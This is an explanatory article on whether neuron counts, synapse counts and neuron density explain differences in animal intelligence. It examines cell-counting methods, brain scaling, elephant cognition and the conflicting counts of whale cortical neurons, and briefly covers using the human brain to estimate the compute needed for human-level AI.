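# Neuron Counts, Synapse Counts and Neuron Density as Explanations of Animal Intelligence, and Their Use in Estimating the Scale of Human-Level AI

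## What neuron counts, synapse counts and densities measure

Animal species differ widely in cognitive ability, meaning how well their members solve new problems. Researchers measure this ability with laboratory tests or records of behaviour in the wild, but they have no single agreed scale. Biologists have long looked for a property of the brain that would account for the differences, such as its mass, the number of its nerve cells, the number of connections between those cells, or how closely the cells sit together. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) also use these figures for the human brain as a guide to how large a machine with human abilities would have to be.

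Brain mass is the easiest of these properties to measure, but it corresponds poorly to intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) lists brains of up to 9,200 g in sperm whales and up to 6,000 g in elephants, against 1,350 to 1,400 g in the average human. Crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. A gorilla and an ox both have brains of about 500 g but behave very differently.

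One possible correction for body size is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for an animal of its size. On a scale where the cat scores 1, humans score about 6 or 7, some dolphins 4 to 5, gorillas and chimpanzees 1.5 to 3, and elephants 1.1 to 2.4. Humans come first, as most people would expect, but capuchin monkeys score 2.4 to 4.8, mostly above gorillas and chimpanzees, which researchers often consider more able. The quotient also depends heavily on how expected brain mass is calculated. Mahon notes that different studies assume it rises with body mass to a power between about 0.55 and 0.8. For an animal a thousand times heavier than the standard species, the lower power predicts a brain 45 times as heavy and the higher one a brain 251 times as heavy. The choice of power can therefore change the animal's quotient more than fivefold.

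### The cells, and how many a human has

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its cell body holds the nucleus, branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a branch called the axon sends signals to other cells. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, and a neuron can have thousands of them. Brains also contain non-neuronal cells. Most of these are glia, which support the neurons, and others line blood vessels.

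A neuron count means little unless the reader knows which part of the brain it covers. Most arguments from neuron counts use counts for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian forebrain. Birds lack such a cortex, so comparisons that include them refer more broadly to the pallium, the part of the vertebrate forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, holds most of a mammal's neurons.

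The reference figures for humans come from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), which found an average of 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells in the brains of adult men. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, about 16 billion. Most of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which has 69 billion, or 80% of the total, in 10% of the brain's mass, according to the study's entry in the BioNumbers database. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) gives a count of about 690 million neurons for the rest of the brain, from the brainstem to the structures beneath the cortex.

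The figure of 86 billion is also an average from only four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated the uncertainty that results from so small a sample. The four counts have a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, which gives a standard error of 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion. A 95% confidence interval for four counts extends 3.182 standard errors on either side of the average, so the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion. A second study applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, and correcting in proportion to mass would raise their average to about 79 billion. Goriely doubts that correction because the heavier brains among the five did not have more neurons. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the second set of counts, defended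 the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), and stressed the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains.

The count for the human cortex is no more certain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study individuals differed by 100% or more. Errors of this size matter little when comparing species whose counts differ tenfold, but they would undermine any argument that depends on one species having a fifth more neurons than another.

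### How the measures depend on one another

Neuron density is the number of neurons per milligram or per cubic millimetre of tissue, and synapse density is the number of synapses per cubic millimetre. Simple arithmetic connects them to the totals:

- neurons = neuron density × amount of tissue
- synapses = synapse density × volume of tissue
- synapses per neuron = synapse density ÷ neuron density

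The last line follows from the other two, since the volume cancels when both densities refer to the same piece of tissue.

Because the amount of tissue varies so much between species, the measures can rank the same two animals in opposite orders. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of mouse and human neurons, reports about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the temporal cortex of the mouse and about 25,700 in that of the human. But a whole mouse brain weighs about half a gram and has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. Even a cortex that filled all of that space at the mouse's density would have only 69 million neurons, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex. If a cubic millimetre of cortex has the same number of synapses in both species, humans also rank higher on synapses per neuron, with about 5.4 times as many as mice.

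A chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) points out that if synapse density were the same in all species, the number of synapses would be proportional to brain size. Whales and elephants would then have more synapses than humans, and a cow would have about as many as a chimpanzee, since both have brains of about 400 g.

Density is also a rough measure of cell size. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches, each with one pit. The larger the peaches, the fewer fit in the bowl, and the fewer pits there are per litre. Similarly, a low density of neuronal nuclei implies large neurons, counting all their branches. This works because the density of non-neuronal cells varies little between species. Density does not show whether the cell body or the branches have grown.

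### Two ways of counting cells

Researchers can't count billions of cells one by one, so they count a small sample and scale up. The older method is to count cells in slices of tissue under a microscope. A nucleus cut in two appears in both neighbouring slices, so a naive count includes it twice. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that the possible error is larger when the nuclei are thicker relative to the slices.

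Stereology avoids the double count by careful sampling. The researcher hardens the tissue, slices it and stains the cells, then picks a random starting slice and takes, say, every twentieth slice after it. The researcher then places small counting frames at regular intervals on each chosen slice. MBF Bioscience's *Cell Counting* calls this systematic random sampling. Each frame is the face of an imaginary box within the thickness of the slice. The researcher focuses down through the box and counts a nucleus only if its top lies inside. Each nucleus has only one top, so none is counted twice. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, made a direct count using a common rule for cells at the edges of the box. They included cells that crossed three chosen faces and left out those that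 crossed the other three.

The final step is to divide the number of neurons counted by the fraction of the tissue sampled. Suppose the researcher took one slice in 20, the frames covered 1% of each slice, and the boxes took up half its thickness. The sample is then 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/2, or 1/4,000 of the tissue, so a count of 500 neurons gives an estimate of 2 million. Another version, described on stereology.info, multiplies the density of neurons in the boxes by the volume of the region.

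Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005. It removes the need for elaborate sampling by destroying the structure of the tissue, so that any drop of the result is as good as any other. Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, gives the full protocol, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Soak the tissue in paraformaldehyde for two to four weeks, which toughens the nuclei.
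2. Cut out the region of interest and weigh it.
3. Grind it in a glass tube with detergent. The detergent dissolves the outer membranes of the cells and leaves the nuclei whole.
4. Rinse all the nuclei into a measuring tube, add a dye that makes DNA glow blue, top up the liquid to a known volume and mix until the nuclei spread evenly.
5. Count the nuclei in four tiny samples. If the standard deviation of the four counts exceeds 15% of their average, mix again and recount.
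6. Add an antibody against NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and check at least 500 nuclei to see what share of them carries it.

For example, if the samples average 80 nuclei per 0.0001 ml, the liquid contains 800,000 per millilitre, or 40 million in 50 ml. If 300 of 500 nuclei carry NeuN, 60% of the cells are neurons, so the region had 24 million neurons and 16 million other cells. Dividing each count by the weight from step 2 gives the densities.

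The cell count assumes only that every cell has exactly one nucleus. The neuron count also relies on NeuN, which a few types of neuron lack, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. But the method is fast. A rat brain takes a morning and an elephant brain about six months, according to *Lessons from Making Brain Soup*, Herculano-Houzel's own account of the work in Scientific American. Stereology would be impractically slow on whole brains of that size.

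*Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, points out that grinding destroys all information about how the cells lay in the tissue, and that the researcher must first cut out the region accurately, which rules out small regions and single layers. Where both methods can be used, they can agree well. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compares them in the primary visual cortex of a single chimpanzee, with stereology on the left half of the brain and the isotropic fractionator, in its original form and in an automated one, on the right. But agreement in one well-defined region does not guarantee agreement on a whole cortex. For the minke whale, stereology gave 12.8 billion cortical neurons, while *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion using the isotropic fractionator.

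### Scaling exponents

With counts from dozens of species, researchers can estimate how fast one quantity grows with another by fitting a curve of the form y = a·x^b, where b is the scaling exponent. If x rises tenfold, y changes by a factor of 10^b. An exponent of 1 means y grows in proportion to x, a larger one means y grows faster than x, and a negative one means y shrinks as x grows.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.29 in non-primate mammals and 1.13 in primates. With these exponents, a hundredfold rise in neurons goes with a brain about 380 times as heavy in non-primate mammals and about 180 times as heavy in primates. For the cortex alone, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that neuron density falls as the number of neurons rises, steeply in non-primate mammals and only slightly in primates. The table shows the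 changes that go with a tenfold rise in neurons. Its last row follows from the one above it, because mass is the number of neurons divided by their density.

| Quantity | Exponent, non-primates | Effect of ten times the neurons | Exponent, primates | Effect of ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.29 | × 19.5 | 1.13 | × 13.5 |
| Cortical neuron density | −0.69 | × 0.21 | −0.15 | × 0.71 |
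| Cortical mass, from density | 1.69 | × 49 | 1.15 | × 14 |

When the number of neurons in a non-primate cortex increases tenfold, density falls to about a fifth and the amount of tissue grows 49-fold. With the same increase in a primate cortex, density falls only to 71% of its original value and tissue grows 14-fold.

These numbers are approximate. When Herculano-Houzel and colleagues fitted the mass of the primate cortex directly, they got an exponent of 1.09 instead of 1.15, so ten times the neurons would need 12 times the tissue. The difference between the exponents is within the margins of error. The estimate for other mammals has changed more. Using data from more species, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put the density exponent at −0.56, which means ten times the neurons would need about 36 times the tissue rather than 49. With either figure, the non-primate cortex has to expand at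 least two and a half times as much as the primate cortex for the same increase in neurons.

A baboon's cortex has ten times as many neurons as an antelope's of similar size, according to the Scientific American article. For a cortex of about 2 kg, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate 3.4 billion neurons from the non-primate curve and 35.9 billion from the primate curve. Brain mass is therefore a rough guide to the number of neurons within one of these groups, but not between them.

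Goriely worries that researchers build scaling laws on counts as uncertain as the human one. If a method missed a fifth of the neurons in every species, only the constant a would change, not the exponent. But a percentage error that grew with brain size would change the exponent.

### Parameters, FLOP and the brain as a yardstick

An artificial neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters. Many parameters set the strength of a connection between two units of the network, so people often compare a parameter with a synapse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

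Forecasters look at the human brain because it is the one system that certainly has human-level abilities, and they can measure its size before anyone has built a machine with those abilities. They extend to machines the idea, which the chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* states for animals, that if neurons are the computational units of the brain, a brain with more of them should be able to compute more. Forecasters also have to choose what to count. The whole human brain has more than five times as many neurons as its cortex, so a forecaster who counts the whole brain and one who counts only the cortex can differ by that factor before converting neurons into FLOP/s.

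## The elephant's large brain and few cortical neurons

An African elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a human's, yet few people would expect an elephant to outdo a human at solving new problems. Elephants are therefore a good test of whether neuron counts explain intelligence better than brain mass does. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) applied the isotropic fractionator to the brain of one adult male from an authorised cull in Zimbabwe. They cut the right half into 381 pieces, counted the cells in each and doubled the totals.

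Without its olfactory bulbs, the elephant's brain weighed 4,619 g and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed 2,848 g, more than twice as much as a human cortex, but had only 5.6 billion neurons. The rest of the brain weighed nearly five times as much as in humans but had about the same number of neurons, 0.7 billion.

| Measure | African elephant | Human | Elephant ÷ human |
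|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 4,619 g | about 1,400 g | 3.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion | 3.0 |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 251 billion | 69 billion | 3.6 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.34 |
| Neurons per mg of cortical grey matter | 3,661 | 21,450 | 0.17 |
| Encephalization quotient | 1.3 | 7 to 8 | about 0.2 |

Elephants have a much larger brain than humans, with far more neurons in total and in the cerebellum. If humans have the greater cognitive ability, none of these measures can determine it. Humans do have more cortical neurons than elephants, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that this is the simplest explanation of human abilities that fits the data.

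Humans also rank first on two other measures in the table, neuron density and encephalization quotient, but both give implausible results in other comparisons. Density would rank mice above humans, since neurons are packed several times as densely in the mouse cortex. The encephalization quotient gives the elephant about the same score as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, which fits poorly with how elephants behave. The number of cortical neurons is therefore the best measure in this comparison, though comparing two species can rule out a measure much more easily than it can confirm one.

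### Objections to the inference

Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. An elephant has 256 billion of these neurons, about three times the human total of 85 billion, so it should be more capable than a human. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, a Nautilus extract from her book *The Human Advantage*, she writes that a higher total in the elephant would have disproved her hypothesis that cognitive powers come with sheer numbers of neurons. When the total did turn out to be higher, she ruled out the cerebellum, because including it would have implied that elephants are more capable than humans. She therefore settled on the cortex partly because it gives the ranking that people expect.

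The belief that humans are better problem-solvers than elephants doesn't come from counting neurons, so it is fair to reject a measure that contradicts it. Herculano-Houzel had also predicted a low cortical count. She expected about 3 billion neurons in the cortex and 21 billion in the cerebellum if the elephant's brain scaled like a rodent's, or 62 billion and 159 billion if it scaled like a primate's. Small relatives of the elephant, such as the golden mole, had already been found to scale much like rodents.

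The cortical count of 5.6 billion neurons was nearly double the rodent forecast but only one-eleventh of the primate one. The cerebellum's 251 billion neurons were twelve times the rodent forecast and also exceeded the primate one. The rodent forecast therefore did well for the cortex and badly for the cerebellum. It predicted only how many neurons elephants have, so its success for the cortex doesn't show that cortical neurons determine ability.

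The count also comes from half of one animal's brain, which may not be typical. The brain's size was within the range of 4,050 to 5,220 g that *Large brains and cognition* (Hart, Hart and Pinter-Wollman, 2008) gives for adult elephants. Its cerebellum may have been unusually large, at 25.4% of the brain's mass, while other measurements put the elephant average at about 18% of brain volume. Reducing the cerebellum to 18% at the same neuron density would leave about 178 billion neurons, still more than twice the human number.

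The elephant would match the human average only if its true number of cortical neurons were almost three times the reported count. Older estimates, which multiply neuron density by the volume of the cortex, are higher, but not by that much. One based on measurements published by the anatomist Haug in 1987 comes to 7 or 8 billion. Hart and colleagues used a higher density and a larger volume and got 12.5 billion, compared with 17.4 billion for humans. The elephant comes out ahead only if its highest estimate is compared with the lowest human one, about 10 billion.

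It is much less certain whether elephants or chimpanzees have more cortical neurons, because the difference is small enough that the ranking depends on the method used. Hart and colleagues put the chimpanzee cortex at 6.7 billion neurons, about half their figure for the elephant. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues put it at about 8 billion, well above the elephant's 5.6 billion.

The hardest problem is how to justify leaving the elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons out of the comparison. The cerebellum is best known for controlling movement, but loops of nerve fibres connect it with nearly all of the cortex, including the prefrontal areas that take part in planning and decisions. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues accept that it contributes to cognition, and note that the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the cerebellum linked to it expanded together in primate evolution.

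"The Elephant Brain in Numbers" compares the elephant with previously studied mammals, in which the cerebellum has on average 4.2 neurons for each one in the cortex. At that ratio, the elephant's cerebellum would have about 24 billion neurons. It has 44.8 for each cortical neuron, or about 227 billion more than expected. The paper suggests that these extra neurons handle sensation and movement in the trunk, which has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit its movements. It presents this as speculation, since nobody had traced the connections between the elephant's cerebellum and cortex.

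If the explanation is right, the elephant is consistent with both the cortical hypothesis and Herculano-Houzel's earlier version, which counts neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. Excluding the surplus, that combined count is about 29 billion in the elephant and 85 billion in humans. The elephant would then give no reason to think that the cerebellum is irrelevant to cognitive ability, but it would be a reason to distrust raw totals when one species may have added a vast number of neurons for a special purpose.

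The same problem arises within the cortex, part of which serves the senses and the body. Hart and colleagues tried to subtract that part by comparing African and Asian elephants and attributing the difference in brain volume to the difference in body mass. An extra 1,000 kg of body went with an extra 200 cubic centimetres of brain. At that rate, a female Asian elephant of 2,500 kg would need 500 of her 1,800 cubic centimetres of cortex to run her body. Subtracting the same proportion from the newer count of 5.6 billion cortical neurons would leave about 4 billion. The method is crude, but some adjustment of this kind is reasonable, and a simple count of cortical neurons does not include one.

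### What elephants can do

Whether 5.6 billion cortical neurons is a plausible number for an elephant depends on how able elephants are. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that elephants and great apes share some abilities, such as cooperating and recognising themselves in mirrors, because both have more cortical neurons than most mammals. The researchers give figures of 8 or 9 billion for great apes and 1 to 3 billion for macaques and baboons.

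The mirror evidence comes from three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo. Researchers put a large mirror in the enclosure, then painted a visible mark on one side of each elephant's head and a sham mark on the other. All three elephants inspected the mirror and tested it with their own movements, but only one used it to touch the visible mark. Hart and colleagues point out that chimpanzees don't do much better, since three of seven passed in one careful study. But success in this test may have little to do with having many cortical neurons. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) notes reports that two species of the crow family and a cleaner fish have passed.

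Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested body awareness without a mirror. They asked Asian elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person. An elephant could pass the stick only after stepping off the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often in these trials than in controls where their weight on the mat made no difference.

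The standard test of cooperation uses a rope threaded around a table of food that is out of reach. Two animals must pull both ends together, because the rope comes loose if one pulls alone. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* that elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive before pulling. They also report that cooperation soon collapsed when one elephant could take all the food.

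Chimpanzees, wolves, dolphins and keas (a New Zealand parrot) also wait for a partner. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, found that keas could wait for up to 65 seconds, and did so only when they needed a partner to get the food. The test can therefore show that elephants are among the abler animals, but it cannot measure how able they are.

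Elephants use simple tools. They swat flies with branches, which they sometimes modify first, scratch themselves with sticks, and throw things at rodents that compete with them for fruit. Hart and colleagues found nothing as elaborate as a chimpanzee cracking a nut between a hammer stone and an anvil.

Some researchers think elephants excel at memory. In the Namib desert, elephants travelled up to 195 km to places where rain had fallen, arriving within three days of the rain starting. In the dry season they visited water holes that were sometimes more than 60 km apart. These journeys imply that elephants remember the locations, but the tracking study did not test memory directly.

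More telling evidence comes from a severe drought in Tanzania's Tarangire National Park in 1992–94. Clans led by older females left the park to find food. Clans that had lost their older females to poachers stayed, and their members died at more than twice the rate. Only females aged 35 or older could have lived through a comparable drought. Experience of that earlier drought is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the comparison is observational, and poaching could have weakened the clans that stayed in other ways.

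Experiments on social knowledge support the same conclusion. Researchers in Amboseli National Park in Kenya played recorded calls to wild families and found that elephants can recognise about 100 other individuals by voice, typically from 1 to 1.5 km away. Families with older matriarchs were better at telling familiar callers from strangers and produced more calves per female. Captive male elephants still responded selectively to the scent of their mothers' urine decades after separation.

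Hart and colleagues also collected reports of elephants lifting injured companions. In one case, an unrelated female reached a fallen matriarch within two minutes, raised her with her tusks and tried to make her walk. Such events are rare, and what the helper understands about the other's condition is open to interpretation.

### Tests built for hands and eyes

Elephants do worse on the puzzles that psychologists usually set for primates. Hart and colleagues describe several failures:

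- Two Asian elephants did poorly at pulling in a cord to get something they wanted, a task that chimpanzees, rhesus monkeys and some birds manage well.
- Fifteen elephants that had learned to remove a lid from a bucket to get food showed little grasp of cause and effect when the bucket was already open.
- Five elephants could have tipped food off a raised platform with a long stick that lay nearby, but none did.
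- Among working elephants in Burma, some learned in a few trials to choose between black and white or between large and small, while others never learned.

These tests may underrate elephants. Their eyes' fields of view overlap much less than those of primates, and their eyesight may be less sharp. They also depend heavily on smell, touch and hearing. A stick that a chimpanzee would see as a way to reach a banana may mean little to an animal that searches for food by smell. The trunk serves as both nose and hand, so an elephant gripping a stick with it is less able to smell and feel for the food. These differences can explain poor results on the cord, the stick and the visual choices more easily than on the open bucket.

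A recent experiment on self-control shows how much a test's design can matter. In an earlier study of many species, Asian elephants did badly on a task in which they had to watch a person move food from one hiding place to another. In *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) doubted that such a task suits elephants, which rely less on sight and do not follow human pointing. They gave 16 elephants in Thailand a box to explore with their trunks.

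Each elephant first learned to reach around an opaque box to an opening at the top or bottom. The researchers then switched to a transparent box with holes in the front, so the elephant could see and smell the food straight ahead and had to resist reaching directly for it. The elephants found the opening about as fast as before, in 1.2 seconds on average compared with 1.5 seconds with the opaque box.

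The experimenters doubt that this result reflects self-control, because the sight and smell of the food may never have tempted the elephants to reach forward. They put more weight on trials in which they turned the box so that its opening faced a new direction. The average time rose from 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, then fell over four trials with the opening in the same place. The elephants evidently had to overcome a habit and did so quickly, but ordinary learning would also make them faster with practice. The experiment weakens the case that elephants have unusually poor self-control, but it doesn't show how they compare with apes.

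Elephants do not always succeed when researchers change the design of a test. In a 2025 study by Hope and colleagues, a person dropped food into a tube that forked into two openings, and an elephant had to choose where to put its trunk. The researchers left out the usual visual demonstration and let the elephants feel the tube and smell food at both openings. Four-year-old children quickly learn to cover both openings with their hands, while two-year-olds and great apes covered only one in the original version of the test.

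Eight of the 12 elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, did so regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. After that, she covered both openings in 46% of her solo trials and got the food in 62%, compared with the 50% expected from covering one side. Since Nammei needed so many trials, her success looks more like learning than sudden insight. Although the test was adapted to smell and touch, it can still favour a child's body over an elephant's, because a child has two hands for the two openings, while an elephant must bend its single trunk into a scoop.

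### Neurons with long branches

Counting neurons gives an elephant's cortical neuron the same weight as a human's, though the two differ greatly in size and shape. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues calculate from the low density of neurons that the average neuron in the elephant's cortical grey matter, including its branches, is 10 to 40 times as large as in other mammals.

In *Neuronal morphology in the African elephant (Loxodonta africana) neocortex*, Jacobs, Lubs and colleagues (2010) traced 75 cortical neurons from two males. They used a stain that completely fills only a few cells, so their branches stand out under a microscope. Pyramidal neurons are the most common type in the cortex. In primates and rodents, their main dendrite typically rises straight towards the surface, but in the elephant it usually split close to the cell body into two branches in a V shape. The elephant cortex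 also lacked a visible layer IV, one of the six layers found in primates.

The dendrites around the base of these cells had a total length only 3 to 7% greater than those of human neurons the same researchers had traced earlier. But the elephant's dendrites reached about 750 micrometres from the cell body, nearly twice as far as the human ones. Each stretch between branching points was 23 to 36% longer, and there were 16 to 34% fewer stretches. Elephant neurons therefore gather signals from a wider area but have fewer branching points at which to combine them. The slices of tissue were only 120 micrometres thick and cut off many dendrites, so the real difference in reach may be larger. The researchers could not tell what functions the sampled areas served.

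Hart and colleagues had already proposed that elephants integrate information slowly and over long distances. In a large brain, signals between distant areas take longer to arrive. Primates limit the delay by doing more of their processing in small local circuits. In an earlier model that Hart and colleagues cite, 98% of human cortical neurons connect only within their own or a neighbouring module, compared with 93% in chimpanzees and 91% in elephants. They infer that a larger share of elephant neurons send signals to distant parts of the cortex. This would help elephants connect places, seasons and individuals over many years, but put them at a disadvantage in fast or intricate tasks.

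The wide reach of the dendrites fits this idea, but Jacobs and colleagues measured where neurons receive signals, not how far they send them or how long the signals take. Slow processing also doesn't easily explain the failures with the open bucket and the stick, since neither puzzle obviously required speed. If the idea is right, though, a cortical neuron contributes something different in an elephant than in a chimpanzee, and equal counts would not imply equal abilities.

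The elephant's memory is also hard to explain by neuron counts alone. The hippocampus is essential for forming memories of places, and the elephant's is slightly larger than a human's. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found only 37 million neurons in it. Together with the neighbouring amygdala, it has about 65 million, compared with roughly 250 million in the same two structures in humans. Elephants therefore perform their feats of navigation and recognition with about a quarter as many neurons in these structures as humans have, though nobody has compared the two species on the same memory test.

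## Two conflicting counts of whale neurons

Some whales may have far more cortical neurons than humans do, which could refute the view that cognitive ability depends on the number of these neurons. Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007), in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, used stereology to estimate that the common minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up nearly all of a whale's cerebral cortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, studied ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin, from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They found an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, more than twice the usual human figure of 16 billion.

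Killer whales may have even more cortical neurons. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times*, say that killer whales have more than any other mammal. Their figures for neuron density and the amount of grey matter imply about 43 billion.

If these figures are right, humans don't have the most cortical neurons, and the measure that worked best for elephants fails for dolphins. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that neuron counts have limited value for comparing the abilities of distantly related animals.

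### A much lower count

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues published a very different figure in September 2025. They took the right half of the brain of one adult male minke whale, killed in Iceland's commercial hunt, and divided its cortex into 148 blocks. They ground up each block, counted its cells with the isotropic fractionator and doubled the total. The cortex weighed 2,052 g but had only 3.2 billion neurons. The cerebellum had 54.2 billion, or 17 for each cortical neuron, compared with about four in most mammals.

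The low cortical count was no surprise to this research group. Whales descend from the same ancestors as hoofed mammals such as cattle and hippopotamuses, and in 2014 the group had used counts from hoofed mammals to predict about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale. Their current formula for whales and hoofed mammals is:

cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.600

The first factor is about 25.4 million. For the minke's 2,684 g brain, the second is about 114, so the formula gives 2.9 billion neurons, slightly below the actual count. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the mass of the brain adds only about 52% more neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues therefore predict only about 5 billion for blue and fin whales, whose brains weigh around 7 kg. The 9,200 g sperm whale brain that Mahon lists would have about 6 billion. A whale would need a brain of more than 45 kg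 to have as many neurons as the human cortex.

The table compares counts made on tissue slices with counts or predictions based on the isotropic fractionator. The human figure from slices is calculated from Scientific American's *Are Whales Smarter Than We Are?*, which puts the minke whale's 12.8 billion neurons at two-thirds of the human number.

| Species | Brain mass | From slices of tissue | From the isotropic fractionator |
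|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,400 g | about 19 billion | 16 billion (counted) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion (counted) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion | 3.5 billion (predicted) |
| Killer whale | 6,215 g | about 43 billion | 4.8 billion (predicted) |
| Harbour porpoise | about 500 g | 14.9 billion | 1.1 billion (predicted) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict a higher count for the porpoise, 2.2 billion, but they assume its brain weighs 1,735 g. That looks like a mistake, since Ridgway and colleagues describe the porpoise's brain as a third the size of a bottlenose dolphin's, which weighs about 1,560 g.

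The two methods give similar results for humans but fourfold different results for the minke whale. Even the higher minke figure is below the human one. Whether humans have the most cortical neurons depends on how many dolphins have, and nobody has yet published a count of a dolphin's cortex using the isotropic fractionator.

### Whether undersampling explains the difference

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined only 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each neuron they counted stood for about 60 million. They seem to have placed about 20 counting frames on each slice, or 240 to 260 in all, so the average frame would have contained less than one neuron.

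Glia are much more common than neurons in whale cortex, so the same frames would have contained roughly ten times as many of them. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that this was enough to estimate glia reliably, but not neurons. As evidence, they note that the two methods agree on glia. Eriksen and Pakkenberg found 98.2 billion glia. The new study found 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells, of which about a third would be cells lining blood vessels, leaving 89 billion glia.

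But a small sample makes an estimate imprecise, not necessarily too high. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, stereology gives a proper total if researchers can identify every cell and sample correctly at every stage. Empty frames don't bias the estimate, because they are included in the average. If neurons were scattered at random, a count of 215 would have a standard error of about 7%. Real neurons are less evenly spread, so the error would be larger, but a fourfold excess suggests a problem with where the frames fell or how the researchers identified cells.

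In the new study, neuron density in blocks of cortical grey matter ranged from 1,177 to 4,510 neurons per milligram, with an average of 2,367. The earlier count implies an average of about 11,300, more than twice the density of the densest block, so sampling too many dense regions can't explain the whole difference. Sampling too much of a dense layer might explain more of it, because each block mixed all the layers together and a single layer could be denser than any block.

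Undersampling is an even weaker explanation for the pilot whales. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, in boxes with a face of 4,500 square micrometres and a height of 20 micrometres. At the density they reported, each box held about 2.8 neurons, so they must have used about 70 boxes per brain. If a pilot whale had 3.5 billion cortical neurons, those 70 boxes should have held fewer than 20 neurons in total. Chance could not plausibly produce counts so far above 20 in all ten brains, and the lowest of the ten estimates was 29.1 billion neurons.

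The agreement on glia is also weaker than it first appears. The new study's 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells include 85.4 billion in the white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the grey matter. Mortensen and colleagues did not count cells in the white matter. If Eriksen and Pakkenberg didn't either, their figure should be compared with the 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells in the grey matter, of which about 32 billion would be glia. In that case they found three times as many glia as the new study and nearly five times as many neurons, and an error that affected only neurons could not explain both differences.

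Shrinkage of the samples could explain only a small part of the difference between the two counts. If samples shrink after researchers have measured the volume of the cortex, the cells in them sit closer together and the estimated total is too high for every type of cell. Mortensen and colleagues put this shrinkage at less than 5%.

The isotropic fractionator could also have undercounted neurons, because it counts any neuron that the NeuN antibody fails to stain as a non-neuronal cell. Only about 5% of the cells in the minke's grey matter were counted as neurons, so the method could have missed many because of poor staining. But poor staining would not explain the difference in total cells, which numbered about 50 billion in the minke's grey matter, compared with 111 billion neurons and glia in the earlier study. The cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

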